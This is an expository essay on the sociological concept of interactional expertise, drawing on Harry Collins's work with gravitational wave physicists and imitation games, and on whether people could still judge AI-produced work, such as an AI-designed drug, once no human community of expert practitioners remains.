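# Whether interactional expertise survives without a human community of contributory experts

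## Interactional expertise and the argument that it would lapse

Interactional expertise is the ability to speak the language of a specialism with understanding. Practitioners have it, and occasionally so do people who cannot do the specialism's work. The sociologists Harry Collins and Robert Evans, who developed the concept, hold that people acquire the ability through long conversation with practitioners. If AI systems come to outperform every human practitioner in a field, that conversation may stop, or it may continue but concern methods that the best work no longer uses. It is unclear whether anyone could then still understand the field well enough to judge what the machines produce.

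Collins himself is the standard example of the ability. According to Mills and Collins (2021), in their published correspondence *Science as Craftwork with Integrity*, he studied physics and maths at school, turned to sociology, and then went back into laboratories to watch scientists at work. This led him to the physicists trying to detect gravitational waves, which are minute stretchings of space that reach the Earth from violent events such as collisions of black holes. Collins (2016), in *Studies of Expertise and Experience*, says he spent more than forty years among these physicists. He was especially involved for ten years from the mid-1990s, when he went to most of the field's conferences around the world and emailed his friends in it continually. By the late 1990s he could talk physics with them fluently and technically, though he had never built any apparatus, done any of the calculations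 or helped to write a paper for publication.

*Expertise Revisited I* (Collins and Evans, 2015) reproduces part of an argument that illustrates this fluency. In 2000 Collins was arguing with Barry Barish, the director of LIGO, a project to detect gravitational waves with laser instruments whose arms are four kilometres long. Collins was defending the view of Bob Spero, a disaffected LIGO scientist who thought the project did not yet understand the noise in its 40-metre prototype well enough to go ahead with $100 million machines. Barish gave the seemingly decisive reply that the prototype was already about as quiet as LIGO needed, that no large source of noise in it was unexplained, and that arms a hundred times longer would provide the rest of the sensitivity.

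Collins asked whether the prototype had been running "power-recycled", an arrangement that sends laser light back into the instrument to build up its power. It had not, so Collins asked why the big detectors needed power-recycling if they were only a matter of scaling up. Barish said that longer arms need more light. Collins then asked whether there could be noise that depended on the configuration and that the prototype had never shown. Barish said that of course there could, but that it would be technical noise, which is boring and takes hard work to remove, and he distinguished this from fundamental noise. The argument continued, and Collins cited a previous director who had claimed that unexpected noise turned up whenever the configuration changed.

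A reader of a good popular book could have followed Barish's point about scaling up. Knowing what to ask next was harder. Collins tested readers on this in a note written for publication, breaking off the transcript just before his question and inviting them to work out what he should say. He later passed more formal tests, in which physicists could not tell his written answers from a practitioner's. But Collins and Evans quote his 2004 book *Gravity's Shadow*, where he wrote that interactional expertise is in nearly every case an insufficient basis for a judgement of this sort. Barish had to act on the answer and take responsibility for it, while Collins's opinion had no consequences. They call this a sociological reason rather than an epistemological one, because they attribute the problem to Collins's position and not to a failure to understand the physics.

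### The terms

The physicists Collins talked to have contributory expertise, the ability to do the work of a specialism and add to it. Someone who designs the suspensions for an interferometer's mirrors has it. Collins, Evans and Weinel (2016), in *Expertise revisited II*, admit that the border between contributory and interactional expertise has been troublesome from the start. A peer reviewer, for instance, works mainly with interactional expertise but clearly contributes to the field. They leave the problem open because, they say, it does little practical harm.

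Contributory experts also have interactional expertise, because they need their field's language to learn its craft. Collins and Evans call someone who has the language but none of the craft a special interactional expert. Examples include Collins himself, in physics, and a sports coach who never played the sport.

Such a person learns a practice language, the way of talking particular to a practice. Barish's line between technical and fundamental noise is part of the practice language of gravitational wave physics. A glossary would not be enough to teach a practice language, because so much of it is tacit knowledge, which people use but have not put, or cannot put, fully into words. Collins and Evans base their classification of expertises on tacit knowledge in *Rethinking Expertise*. Before he took up gravitational waves, Collins found a clear case of it among scientists trying to build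 a new kind of laser, the TEA laser. Their lasers mostly would not work, and he concluded that reading formal descriptions was no substitute for time spent with people who had built one. Mills and Collins compare relying on such descriptions to learning a spoken language from dictionaries and grammar primers alone.

The underlying idea is that of a form of life, a phrase Collins takes from the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein for the shared practices and language through which a group understands its world. Collins borrows an example from the philosopher Peter Winch. What surgeons do in an operating theatre makes sense only to people who have the idea of a germ, and that idea makes full sense only alongside the things people do about germs. People enter a form of life through immersion, which means taking part in a community's talk over a long period.

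Meta-expertise is the ability to judge other people's expertise or its products. Someone who can tell whether a tiler has laid their kitchen floor properly has a little of it.

### Where the idea came from

For years Collins told audiences that the concept had come out of his fieldwork. When he and Evans searched their old computer files for the 2015 paper, they found that only the name had come from there. The idea came from an earlier dispute about AI.

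The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus argued that computers could not act intelligently because they had no bodies. Douglas Lenat, an AI pioneer, answered with the case of Madeleine, a woman who had been almost totally disabled from birth and yet, according to the neurologist Oliver Sacks, spoke with complete fluency. It seemed, then, that a person could learn a language without taking part in most of what it describes. Collins agreed with Lenat about the body but still denied that computers could be intelligent, because nobody could socialise one, that is, bring it up in a society.

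He worked the point out in a 1996 review of Dreyfus's book *What Computers Still Can't Do*, starting from Wittgenstein's remark that if a lion could speak, we would not understand it. Lions' knees do not bend as human knees do, so a language lions made among themselves would not have chairs in it in the way that English does. But a lion cub with the potential for conversation, if raised among people, would learn to talk about chairs as they do, even though its own knees bend differently. What an individual can talk about depends on the group it lives among, and the bodies and activities of that group as a whole give the language its content.

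Collins and Evans now use the term "separation principle" for the claim that an individual can learn the language of a form of life, and with it come to understand the practice, without practising, but a community cannot have the language without the practice. Collins later illustrated this with tennis. Someone who has used a wheelchair from birth could in principle come to understand tennis by talking at length with tennis players, but there would be no tennis language to learn if nobody played tennis.

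The term "interactional expertise" first appeared in print in *The Third Wave of Science Studies* (Collins and Evans 2002). The paper is mostly about who should have a say when a technical question becomes a public one. Sociologists had shown that political decisions have to be made before scientists can settle what is true, and Collins and Evans proposed to ask who the experts are before anyone knows who is right. They began with sociologists like themselves, who start studying a science with no expertise in it. These sociologists may acquire enough to "interact interestingly with participants" and analyse the field, which is interactional expertise, but they rarely acquire enough to contribute to it.

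In one of their examples, fallout from the Chernobyl disaster contaminated the hills of Cumbria, in the north of England, where farmers had long kept sheep near a nuclear plant. The farmers had no scientific qualifications, but they were contributory experts who knew some things about the ecology of hill sheep that the government's scientists did not. In a reversal of the usual roles, the scientists would have needed interactional expertise in sheep farming to understand what the farmers knew, and they seemed reluctant to acquire or use it.

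Two years later, Collins (2004) gave a fuller account in *Interactional expertise as a third kind of knowledge*. He connected the dispute about AI to the fieldwork and placed interactional expertise between formal knowledge and bodily skill. People acquire it, he wrote, "through linguistic socialisation among the practitioners".

### The argument

Each of these learners had practitioners to learn from. Madeleine lived among people who walked about and sat on chairs, and Collins could argue with Barish. The argument about AI concerns a field that no longer has such people, or in which they no longer do the best work. Frontier practice here means the best current way of doing a field's work, whether people or machines do it.

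1. Judging specialist work on its substance requires interactional expertise.
2. People acquire interactional expertise by immersion in practitioners' talk, and they lose it without that talk.
3. Once AI outperforms every human practitioner in a field, no human community of contributory experts in the frontier practice remains.
4. The talk of AI systems cannot replace that community.
5. A small remaining human practice cannot replace it either.

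Human interactional expertise in the frontier practice therefore lapses, and the judgement that rests on it lapses too.

People who train or oversee AI systems need some way to judge work they cannot do themselves. One way is to understand the work through its language, as Collins understood the physics. If the argument is sound, they can no longer do this in the fields where AI is furthest ahead of them.

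The last three premises rule out three kinds of conversation partner: human experts at the frontier, machines, and people who keep up a smaller or older version of the practice. The conclusion follows only if all three premises are true. If a person could learn the practice language from an AI system, for example, it would not follow even if the human community vanished. On Collins and Evans's view, reading the literature cannot replace conversation. Collins holds that nobody can understand what a published paper means without knowing its place in the social life of its field, and that people gain this knowledge by talking.

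Collins and Evans did not put the argument forward in this form, and they hold only part of it. They accept the first premise, within limits. Collins points out that reviewers have rarely engaged in the practices they are judging, and that managers of large scientific projects choose between technologies without doing the day-to-day technical work. The committees he watched, including high-level ones at the US National Science Foundation, spent their meetings talking rather than doing experiments or calculations. He infers that people in all these roles rely on interactional expertise. But Collins and colleagues also list several kinds of meta-expertise that require no knowledge of the specialists' language, such as a whistle-blower's recognition that somebody has been dishonest, so the premise has to be about judging work on its substance. The premise also makes interactional expertise necessary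 for such judgement but not sufficient, which fits what Collins wrote about himself and Barish.

The second premise combines a claim about immersion with a claim about loss. Collins and Evans insist that interactional expertise requires immersion. They complain of an "interactional expertise lite" that would let people claim the ability based on classroom lessons or strong feelings about an issue, and they propose asking how long any supposed interactional expert has spent in the specialists' conversation. They are more tentative about loss, which is the parasitism claim. They suggest that one person's practice language would "atrophy, or become distorted" without continual contact with the talk of those who practise, and they say that the idea still needs testing.

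Premise 3 is an addition to Collins and Evans's account. They wrote about human specialists, whose communities kept practising however their disputes turned out, and had no reason to ask what happens when something else does the work better. The premise is conditional, so it does not depend on how many fields AI has already overtaken. But it requires an argument that a community that is outperformed stops existing as a community at the frontier, and Collins and Evans do not give one.

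Premise 4 is less simple, because Collins has kept writing about AI. In 2016 he still called fluent speech by computers "a distant dream". Collins (2024), in *Why artificial intelligence needs sociology of knowledge*, grants that language models have become startlingly better at handling language and could keep up with changing human knowledge by learning from the internet, but denies that this is the same as socialisation. Collins and Thorne (2026), in *Large Language Models and Scientific Discourse*, compare how these models gather data with how people build scientific knowledge. Both works are about the machines' own abilities, whereas premise 4 is about what a person could learn by talking to them. Moving from the first to the second requires the claim that nobody can pick up a practice language from a speaker that was never socialised into the practice. That claim fits Collins's general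 position, but it would need its own defence.

Premise 5 is also an addition, and numbers alone cannot support it. Collins and Evans noted in 2002 that the group of scientists directly involved in a controversy is often quite small, perhaps a dozen people, and they located the expertise in such groups. A dozen people doing the frontier work might well be enough to learn from, particularly with a larger field around them. The premise is more plausible if the people who remain are doing an older or simpler version of the work and their language reflects that.

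## Which judgements of experts depend on speaking their language

The first premise says that nobody can judge specialist work on its substance without interactional expertise. In *Rethinking Expertise*, Collins and Evans classify most of the ways people judge experts. They divide this meta-expertise into external kinds, which rely on knowing something about the experts, and internal kinds, which rely on some acquaintance with the work. Thomas and Buckmaster (2013), in *Expertise and public policy*, their guide for the Australian parliament, describe the external kinds as ways of deciding whom to believe when one cannot decide what to believe.

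### Judging the experts

Everyone who grows up in a society learns to judge salespeople, politicians and neighbours. Collins and Evans call the use of this skill on experts ubiquitous discrimination. Thomas and Buckmaster give the example of the claim that the moon landings were a hoax. People can reject this claim without being able to analyse the footage or speak any specialist language, because they know how hard it would be to sustain such a hoax. But Collins and colleagues consider the skill too unreliable to count as a contribution to a technical question.

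Local discrimination is the same sort of judgement, made with closer knowledge of the people or institution behind a claim. Residents near the Sellafield nuclear plant in Cumbria distrusted its reassurances about radioactive contamination because they had heard misleading ones before. They could make this judgement without knowing any nuclear physics. Journalists who learn that the tobacco industry is paying a group of scientists can discount their results in much the same way.

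Collins and Evans add three criteria that an outsider can look up: credentials, track record and experience. According to reading notes on the book, *Evans and Collins (2007) Expertises*, credentials exclude experts who have no certificates, and track record excludes people who are new to a public debate, as the Cumbrian sheep farmers were. Experience is the best of the three but does not guarantee competence. Thomas and Buckmaster recommend using several tests of this kind together, including which side has more supporters and who has an interest in the outcome.

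People would keep all of these abilities if a practice language disappeared, but the abilities might be less useful for judging AI, because most of them depend on reading people. An AI system has no career or university post, and no demeanour of the kind people learn to read from a lifetime among salespeople. Local discrimination would still apply to the company that built the system, since the company has interests and a history. Judging by track record carries over best to AI, because anyone can count how often a system has been right.

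### Judging the work

Downward discrimination is the ability to recognise that somebody knows less than oneself. Collins and colleagues mention a protester who argued that genetically modified crops would be radioactive because scientists had used radioactive markers to develop them. Someone who knows a little science can see that this is wrong without being fluent in plant genetics. That is a judgement on substance, so the premise as it stands is too strong. It has to be restricted to work that someone with only a little general science could not fault. An AI that outperformed every practitioner would presumably produce work of that standard most of the time.

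An architect who has never laid a tile can use technical connoisseurship to judge tiling. According to the book, as quoted in the reading notes, this ability depends on interactional expertise alone, which the architect gets from experience of how people in the trade judge such work. Collins and colleagues later widened the term to include users of cars and computers whose preferences influence later designs. These users do not talk like engineers, so they would keep their connoisseurship if the experts' language disappeared, whereas the architect would lose theirs. A driver can say whether a car suits them, but this may have little to do with whether the brakes will last.

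Referred expertise is expertise from one field that someone applies in another, as when a physicist runs a telescope project. Collins and colleagues now divide it into two kinds. The first is technical referred expertise. Someone who applies high-energy physics to the detection of gravitational waves, for example, has to understand both fields, and so needs interactional expertise in the second. The other kind is referred discrimination. A manager may have learned from one group of scientists that people who champion an approach tend to call their own ideas simple and everyone else's unworkable, and so know when to discount such talk in a new field. This requires an understanding of scientists but no interactional expertise in their science.

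Domain-specific discrimination, the judgement that scientists in a field make of one another, does not fit neatly into the division between judging experts and judging work. Gravitational wave physicists have assessed colleagues' experimental results partly by the experimenter's previous failures, the prestige of the university, the style of the presentation and inside information. These are largely judgements of people, but Collins and colleagues class the ability to make them with those that need interactional expertise, because only someone socialised into the field acquires it. If they are right, losing the language would also damage some judgements about whom to trust, which the first premise does not mention.

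A 2008 review of *Rethinking Expertise* in *American Scientist* objected that a juror, an official or a patient could not use the book's scheme to determine which experts to trust in a particular case, or how much interactional expertise would be adequate. The second objection matters here because the premise that interactional expertise is necessary leaves open how much is needed.

### The paper that physicists ignored

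Reading the specialist literature can badly mislead people who don't talk to specialists. *Rejecting knowledge claims inside and outside science* (Collins, 2014) compares what experts and outsiders can base their judgement on when they meet a maverick claim. The working paper that preceded it, *Rejecting Knowledge Claims*, begins with the case of Thabo Mbeki, the president of South Africa, who in 1999 decided against providing antiretroviral drugs to reduce the risk that pregnant women with HIV would infect their babies. He told parliament that, according to a large scientific literature, one of the drugs, AZT, was dangerous, and he urged its members to look at this literature on the internet.

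The papers existed, but Martin Weinel, a sociologist who studied the case, found that by then mainstream scientists had virtually no disagreement about short courses of treatment for pregnant women. The only controversy had ever been about long-term treatment. Someone who read the papers without knowing the researchers could easily have thought the dispute was still going on.

Collins got a chance to study this difference late in 2010, when a physicist he calls John Clapham sent him a paper arguing that LIGO could never work. The light in LIGO's arms travels through a vacuum, and Clapham claimed that gravitational waves would produce an effect only if the light travelled through a dielectric, an insulating material such as glass. Clapham wrote from the physics department of an established university and had published the paper in the journal *Progress in Physics*. It looked to Collins like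 competent physics, and a gravitational wave physicist agreed that it was "professionally done".

Collins emailed the paper and a questionnaire to a dozen scientists in the field. He told them he was interested only in what they did when they came across papers like this, not in whether the argument was valid. Ten replied: five very senior scientists, three leading theorists and two well-established analysts. None of them had heard of the paper, two had heard of the journal, and one had heard of the author. None intended to study it further. Two said they would ask somebody else's opinion.

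Collins and Thorne tabulate eight reasons for ignoring the paper. The first came from Collins's understanding of how scientists work, and the other seven from the respondents. In the working paper, Collins asked which of them he could have used himself. He reasoned that if he could not use one after so long among these physicists, people with less experience of physics probably could not either. The right-hand column below follows his answers, except that the sixth reason is marked as partly open to outsiders, who can at least look up the facts.

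| Reason for ignoring the paper | Could an outsider use it? |
|---|---|
| 1. Training has directed physicists' attention elsewhere | No. The habit comes from immersion |
| 2. Tacit aspects of the paper's style | No. Recognising them takes immersion |
| 3. They had never heard of the journal | No. An outsider has not heard of most good journals |
| 4. They had never heard of the author | No. An outsider has not heard of most good physicists |
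| 5. They had never come across this paper or similar ones by the author | No. An outsider does not know which papers physicists would normally have come across |
| 6. The author has little record of scientific accomplishment | In part. Anyone can look up the record, but judging it takes a sense of what is normal |
| 7. The journal and paper keep to a small circle of authors and citations | In part. Anyone can count citations, but it is unclear how many are too many |
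| 8. It is a typical anti-relativity paper, and anti-relativity is past its "sell-by date" | Hardly. Collins could recognise this, but thought less expert readers could not |

The seventh reason looks the most promising for an outsider. Four respondents remarked on how often Clapham cited himself or the same few obscure journals. But one of the physicists pointed out that Collins cited himself about as often in his paper. An experienced physicist from another field who read a draft searched for Clapham's name online and saw no obvious warning signs. Fringe physics is hard to recognise by its appearance. *Demarcating Fringe Science for Policy* (Collins, Bartlett and Reyes-Galindo, 2017) says that nearly all the papers that physicists' main preprint server rejects look like ordinary scientific papers. AI may make this worse. *Large language models eroding science understanding* (2026) says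 that its non-physicist authors could not have told a chatbot built on fringe papers from a sound one without help.

The study is good evidence that insiders know things outsiders do not. It is weaker evidence for the first premise, because most of the eight reasons concern where the paper came from and what sort of paper it was, not whether gravitational waves affect light in a vacuum. The physicists were therefore mostly using domain specific discrimination. The eighth reason comes closest to that question. A couple of respondents said the effects Clapham relied on, if genuine, would have shown up in many other experiments. Only one said he could dismiss the paper on purely technical grounds, because he had once done calculations that contradicted it, and Collins notes that those calculations rested on premises Clapham was challenging.

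The study also had no comparison group of outsiders, so its claims about them depend largely on Collins's report of his own limits. It did not test whether the physicists were right. Collins says he makes no claim about the physics, and two respondents said unprompted that they might be missing something important. Insiders do make such mistakes: Collins, Bartlett and Reyes-Galindo mention that physics journals discounted or wrongly dismissed work by David Bohm and others on the foundations of quantum theory, an area that later proved valuable to quantum computing.

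Collins's own case partly answers the reviewer's question about how much interactional expertise is enough. He could talk fluently about gravitational wave physics, but he could properly use only one of the eight reasons. Collins and Thorne put this down to his never having served an apprenticeship in physics as a whole. Sorting papers as the physicists did seems to require more than the language of one specialism. Even so, Collins thinks outsiders could learn from hearing the criteria. They might at least stop assuming that a quarrel on the internet means a live scientific controversy.

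Several of the reasons depend on Clapham's obscurity, so a paper by Joseph Weber is an interesting comparison. Weber had started the search for gravitational waves by claiming to have detected them with fairly cheap equipment, though physicists eventually rejected his claims. Because of his reputation, they twice published formal refutations of later work that they would otherwise have ignored. They published one when his claims about the sensitivity of his detectors threatened LIGO's funding, and the other when neutrino scientists considered his new ideas about the detectors before rejecting them. In 1996 he and a co-author published another paper, which physicists ignored.

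Everyone in the field knew who Weber was, so obscurity cannot explain why physicists ignored his paper. An outsider judging by credentials and experience would have had good reason to take it seriously, and would probably have found no rebuttal in the journals, because physicists had not thought one worth writing. Physicists in the field had stopped listening to Weber, and they knew this from talking to one another.

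### Judging upward

The reading notes on *Rethinking Expertise* record a restriction that poses another problem for the argument. External judgements can go in any direction, but internal ones go downward, from people who know more to people who know less. The notes give peer review as an example of downward discrimination, which suggests that equals can also judge each other. The restriction makes sense because someone who knows less than the author often cannot tell a mistake from a point they don't understand.

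Suppose that AI comes to outperform every gravitational wave physicist, while the physicists keep working and talking to each other as before. Whenever they assess the AI's work, they are now judging upward, because the AI is more expert than they are. If upward judgement is unreliable, they have already lost the ability to judge that work reliably, even though nobody has left the field and the practice language is intact. It would then be wrong to attribute this limit to the loss of the community, since the limit existed before that loss.

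The best reply is that people can scrutinise work usefully without knowing more than its author. Collins knew less about interferometers than Barish did, yet his questions about noise led Barish to concede a point, and somebody deciding whether to pay for the detectors would have learned from the exchange what to ask about next. Grant reviewers, who rely on interactional expertise according to Collins and Evans, often know less about a project than the applicants do.

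Physicists working alongside a superior AI could do the same. They could follow its claims, identify its assumptions and propose an experiment to test them. On particular points they might still know more than the AI, and there they would be judging downward. People who did not speak the language could do very little of this. The first premise is therefore defensible if judging means informed scrutiny. If it means reaching a reliable verdict on the AI's best work, the human community could not do that even while it was intact, so its disappearance would make no difference to whether such judgements were possible.

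But the reply is also limited, because Barish and Collins spoke the same practice language and Barish answered the questions frankly. If an AI's best work used concepts for which physicists had no words, they could say little more about it than anyone else. Questions from people with less expertise can also raise false alarms, and the person asking may be unable to tell which ones are false. So losing the community would do the most harm where AI is ahead of human practitioners but they can still follow its work.

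### Checking a drug without the chemistry

Suppose an AI system designs a drug for heart failure and an official has to decide whether patients should get it. By this time nobody, including the official, has interactional expertise in drug design. The official can still check several things.

The most informative test is a trial, in which doctors give the drug to a random half of a large group of patients and the official compares the number of deaths in the two halves. The result does not depend on how the system arrived at the molecule or on whether anyone understands it. But a trial can miss rare or delayed harms. If none of 3,000 treated patients suffers liver failure, the true rate could still be as high as about one in 1,000, by the usual 95 per cent standard. A two-year trial cannot reveal harm that takes ten years to appear. Somebody must also decide beforehand which of the system's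 molecules to try on people and which organs to monitor, and it is hard to choose well without some idea of how the drug is supposed to work.

Formal verification, in which a computer program checks each step of a proof against fixed rules, would help little with the drug itself, though it could show that the software controlling a drip never exceeds a stated dose. It is much more powerful when an AI has written a mathematical proof, because it can confirm that the conclusion follows from the axioms even if no human has understood the argument. But it cannot confirm that the formal statement means what people think it means. The stated dose may be the wrong one, and a definition in the proof may differ slightly from the one mathematicians had in mind. Only someone who understands both the formal statement and the original question can notice such errors.

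The official can also look at the system's past accuracy. If nineteen of its last twenty drugs worked, the next one probably will too, provided that it resembles the others in the ways that matter. But someone has to know which ways those are, because two molecules that look alike to the official may act on the body quite differently. Slow harms from the earlier drugs may also not have appeared yet, so the record may overstate the system's accuracy.

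Finally, the official can ask a second AI system to assess the drug. If the two assessments contradict each other, at least one is wrong, and the official can discover this without understanding either. If they agree, both may still be wrong, because systems trained on similar data may share a mistake. Disagreement leaves the official in much the same position as a member of Mbeki's parliament reading about AZT on the internet. Both sides sound technical, and the official cannot tell a serious objection from one that specialists would have dismissed years ago, so the only way to find out may be to run another trial.

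## Whether talk alone can give an understanding of a practice

The official could judge the drug better if they spoke the language of drug design. According to the second premise, people acquire such a language by immersion in practitioners' talk. Collins and Evans hold that talk alone is enough, so someone who has never made a molecule could come to understand drug design about as well as the chemists do.

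If people can understand a practice only by doing it, the argument becomes simpler, because understanding of the work ends when people stop doing it. If talk alone can give that understanding, people who oversee a field have a way to understand work they cannot do. But AI systems can talk too, so the more that talk can teach, the harder it is to defend premise 4, which denies that AI systems' talk could replace the human community's.

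### The claim and its first evidence

According to the separation principle, an individual can understand a practice through its language alone, but a community cannot. Collins and Evans use "understanding" to mean something that people display in conversation or in answers to questions, as opposed to performance. Collins thinks a person could learn to say everything that cyclists can say about riding by talking to them, though nobody learns to ride that way. Collins and Evans also make the bolder claim that such understanding can be as good as a practitioner's for making technical judgements, which is why an overseer would want it.

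The principle relies on the tacit knowledge that a practice language carries. For example, someone who has often heard LIGO's physicists call a noise "technical" knows how much the word reassures them and which colleagues will not accept it as an answer.

The strong interactional hypothesis is the conjecture that someone who has only the language of a practice could in principle become as fluent as a full practitioner, so that no test using language alone would tell them apart. Collins and Evans offered it as a "bold conjecture" in the philosopher Karl Popper's sense, a risky claim that people should try to refute. They did not really believe it and expected to find where it failed. They also admit that it is hard to test, because someone may fail for lack of opportunity to learn the language, or pass after picking up part of it by watching or doing.

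The first evidence came from Madeleine, the severely disabled woman whose fluency Lenat had cited against Dreyfus. But Collins and Evans warn that Sacks's account of her is not a reliable source for the hypothesis, because he wrote it for a different purpose. They also now think the hypothesis needs modifying, because certain conditions present from birth affect early brain development. A person born with such a condition might never become fully fluent, however much conversation they had. This narrows the hypothesis but does not affect an ordinary adult learning about drug design.

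### The first imitation games

To get better evidence, Collins and Evans adapted the parlour game on which Alan Turing based his test of machine intelligence. In their imitation game, a judge from some group sends written questions to two hidden people. One belongs to that group and answers naturally, and the other pretends to belong. The judge then tries to tell which is which.

A pretender who gets through one game may just have met a poor judge, so the researchers compare two conditions. In one, blind people pretend to be sighted and sighted people judge them. Blind people spend their lives among sighted people's talk, so the judges should do no better than guessing, and the researchers call this the chance condition. In the other, sighted people pretend to be blind and blind people judge them. Few sighted people have spent much time in the conversation of the blind, so the judges should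 usually catch them. This is the identify condition. The researchers score each condition with an identification ratio:

identification ratio = (right guesses − wrong guesses) ÷ all judgements, including "don't know"

A ratio of 0 means that right and wrong guesses cancel out, and a ratio of 1 means that every judge was right.

*Experiments with interactional expertise* (Collins, Evans and colleagues, 2006) described games on colour-blindness and perfect pitch, the ability to name a musical note on hearing it. The game with blind people came later. Lecture slides from the Cardiff School of Social Sciences give the ratios for all three games.

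| Chance condition | Ratio | Identify condition | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour-blind people pretend to see colours normally | 0.05 | People who see colours normally pretend to be colour-blind | 0.33 |
| People with perfect pitch pretend not to have it | 0.00 | People without perfect pitch pretend to have it | 0.73 |
| Blind people pretend to be sighted | 0.13 | Sighted people pretend to be blind | 0.86 |

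In each of those games, the gap between the two conditions was too large to be explained by chance. A game on gender gave ratios of 0.10 and 0.16, a difference that could easily be due to chance. That fits the theory, since women and men live among each other and should be fairly good at passing as the other sex. In a later, more refined version of the game, however, judges of both sexes caught pretenders more often than chance would explain.

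The pitch game is less relevant to the hypothesis than its result of zero suggests. The pretenders who escaped detection were concealing an ability they had, so they did not have to understand anything they could not do. The other half of the game is more relevant. People without perfect pitch were bad at talking as if they had it, presumably because they had spent little time among people who do.

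The game with blind people is the hardest test of the three. Collins and Evans (2016) explain in *A thousand words is worth a picture* that the participants had become blind in their early years. The judges knew this and had instructions to ask only about adult life, so that nobody could answer from memories of seeing.

One sighted judge asked how accurately a person could tell whether a tennis ball had touched the line or landed a millimetre or two outside it. The blind respondent answered that players are often badly placed to judge because they are not usually parallel with the line, and that even a line judge could not detect a one-millimetre gap. When asked about Hawk-Eye, the camera system that tracks the ball, the respondent said it was accurate to within two to four millimetres in cricket.

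The Cardiff School of Social Sciences slides include comments from four more judges who read this exchange. One thought the blind respondent's remarks on human judgement of the ball revealed that the respondent was blind, and another could not believe that a sighted person would say Hawk-Eye made no real difference to watching tennis. The other two leaned towards the wrong answer. One doubted that such specific information about Hawk-Eye had ever been available in audio, and the other found the sighted respondent oddly unfamiliar with it.

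Rodrigo Ribeiro, a co-author of the 2006 paper, later criticised the idea. He and F. P. A. Lima objected that the games measure the judges as much as the pretenders. For example, colour-blind people know that others wrongly suppose colour-blind people read traffic lights by the position of the lamps, so they can use a question about traffic lights to expose pretenders. People with normal colour vision have rarely had to think about how they see, and struggle to invent such questions. Collins and Evans accept that the judge matters, but reply that colour-blind judges could know what other people believe only if they had interactional expertise in those people's world, and that pretenders in the chance condition still have to produce plausible answers.

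That is a fair defence of the idea, but the objection still weakens the numerical evidence. A ratio near zero can result from a fluent pretender, an unimaginative judge or both, and the ratio alone is not enough to tell which. The games also concern ways of perceiving that most people in a society share. Blind people have spent decades surrounded by sighted people's talk, which is far more immersion than anyone gets in a technical specialism.

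### Collins among the physicists

The test of Collins himself did involve a specialism. *An 'Imitation Game' concerning gravitational wave physics* (Collins, 2016) describes how a gravitational wave physicist set seven technical questions by email, which Collins and another physicist in the field answered. Nine more gravitational wave physicists then read both sets of answers, knowing that one set was Collins's, and tried to say which. Seven could not tell, and the other two picked Collins as the real physicist.

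One question was whether a radio wave could have the same effect as a gravitational wave on an interferometer whose mirrors carried opposite electric charges. One respondent wrote that a radio wave would typically change the length of only one arm, whereas a gravitational wave would change both in opposite ways. The other wrote that radio waves do not alter the shape of spacetime, so they could only mimic the effect. A reader of popular science might have given the second answer, but other questions were about details that popular science books seldom cover, such as whether a metal-bar detector keeps ringing after a burst of waves has passed.

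The rules helped Collins in some ways. Collins and Evans report that the test excluded mathematical questions and that nobody asked personal ones, such as who had supervised his doctorate. The organisers edited the answers to remove obvious signs of style, and the judges had to concentrate on substance. The last three conditions seem reasonable in a test of understanding. The ban on mathematics is a larger restriction, because physicists do much of their reasoning in mathematics and Collins could not. His pass is therefore evidence about the part of physics that physicists can discuss in words. An overseer who understood only that part could question the assumptions behind an AI's derivation but would have to trust the steps.

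*Nature* reported the result under the headline "Sociologist fools physics judges". Collins objects to any suggestion of a hoax, because he was answering from an understanding of the physics. Physics World's *spot the physicist* treats the game as a practical way round the puzzle of what it means to learn the language of a form of life in which one cannot fully take part, but the game does not settle that puzzle. Someone who thinks that real understanding includes the feel of aligning a mirror can accept the result and deny that Collins understood, but would then have to explain what difference lacking that feel makes to his judgement.

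Evans also took the test. According to Plaisance and Kennedy (2014), in *A Pluralistic Approach to Interactional Expertise*, he knew a good deal about the field but had not spent time among the physicists, and the judges identified him as an outsider. The comparison is weak because it involves only one person on each side. A second game, arranged by Collins in 2015, gives better evidence that immersion made the difference.

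This time he and eight others answered eight new questions. The others were three gravitational wave physicists, three astronomers or astrophysicists from those physicists' department, and two social scientists who knew Collins's work. Markers scored each answer from 1 ("does not know GW physics") to 4 ("knows GW physics") without knowing who had written it, so the highest possible total was 32. The table gives each group's average total.

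| Who answered | Marks from four gravitational wave physicists | Marks from two social scientists new to the subject |
|---|---|---|
| Three gravitational wave physicists | 27 | 19 |
| Collins | 25 | 20 |
| Three other physicists | 19 | 17 |
| Two social scientists who knew his work | 17 | 19 |

The other physicists' low marks are the most interesting result. They were fully trained in physics, and the best of them had attended the specialists' seminars for years and read their papers while serving on review committees. Collins had no such training but had talked with the specialists much more, and he did better. General scientific education and reading evidently did not replace that conversation. The right-hand column also supports the last section's suggestion about outsiders, since the social scientists new to the subject gave everyone roughly the same marks.

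The groups were tiny, and Collins both ran the test and took it. Two physicists from another university later also marked the answers. One gave almost random marks, but the other gave the gravitational wave physicists 25 and Collins only 19, close to the scores of the non-specialists. Collins finds this puzzling and suspects his style played a part.

Collins also examined the answers on which he and the physicists disagreed. One question was about the Einstein Telescope, a proposed underground detector. He thought the main reason for burying it was to escape small changes in gravity that occur when wind alters the density of the air. That had been the accepted view a decade earlier, but physicists had since concluded that ripples in the ground were the more serious problem. He had missed the change because he no longer spent as much time talking with them, and a practitioner who had been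 away from the field for ten years could have made the same mistake.

### How far the fluency reaches

The written answers in the games allow time to think, so Collins's argument with Barish about noise is a useful supplement. Barish's point about scaling up from the prototype holds only if the length of the arms is the only thing that changes. Collins challenged that condition by asking about power-recycling, because the big detectors would have to run in an arrangement that had not been fully explored on the prototype.

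Collins had learned all this by talking with people who had run interferometers, which he had never done. He was arguing Spero's case, and his evidence that new arrangements bring new noise came from Robbie Vogt, Barish's predecessor. His fluency lay in knowing which part of their experience answered Barish's point. This exchange is a better model of useful oversight than the quiz, because Collins was questioning a plan that its director wanted to carry out.

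Collins still left the decision to the scientists who would have to act on it, but he allowed a possible exception in a passage from *Gravity's Shadow* that Collins and Evans reprint. If gravitational waves caused cancer in people who lived near power lines, scientists used to setting aside small uncertainties for the sake of their own research might need somebody to remind them of those uncertainties, and interactional expertise might deserve more weight. The official's drug is closer to this imagined case than to LIGO, because patients would suffer if the judgement were wrong.

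Collins's fluency also had a limit, as he seems to have been able to question a chain of reasoning but not to build one of his own. He later tried to use his knowledge of physics to work out certain principles of data analysis for himself, and ended up in another heated argument with the physicists. He and Evans now describe the attempt as futile and perhaps misguided.

### The objection from the body

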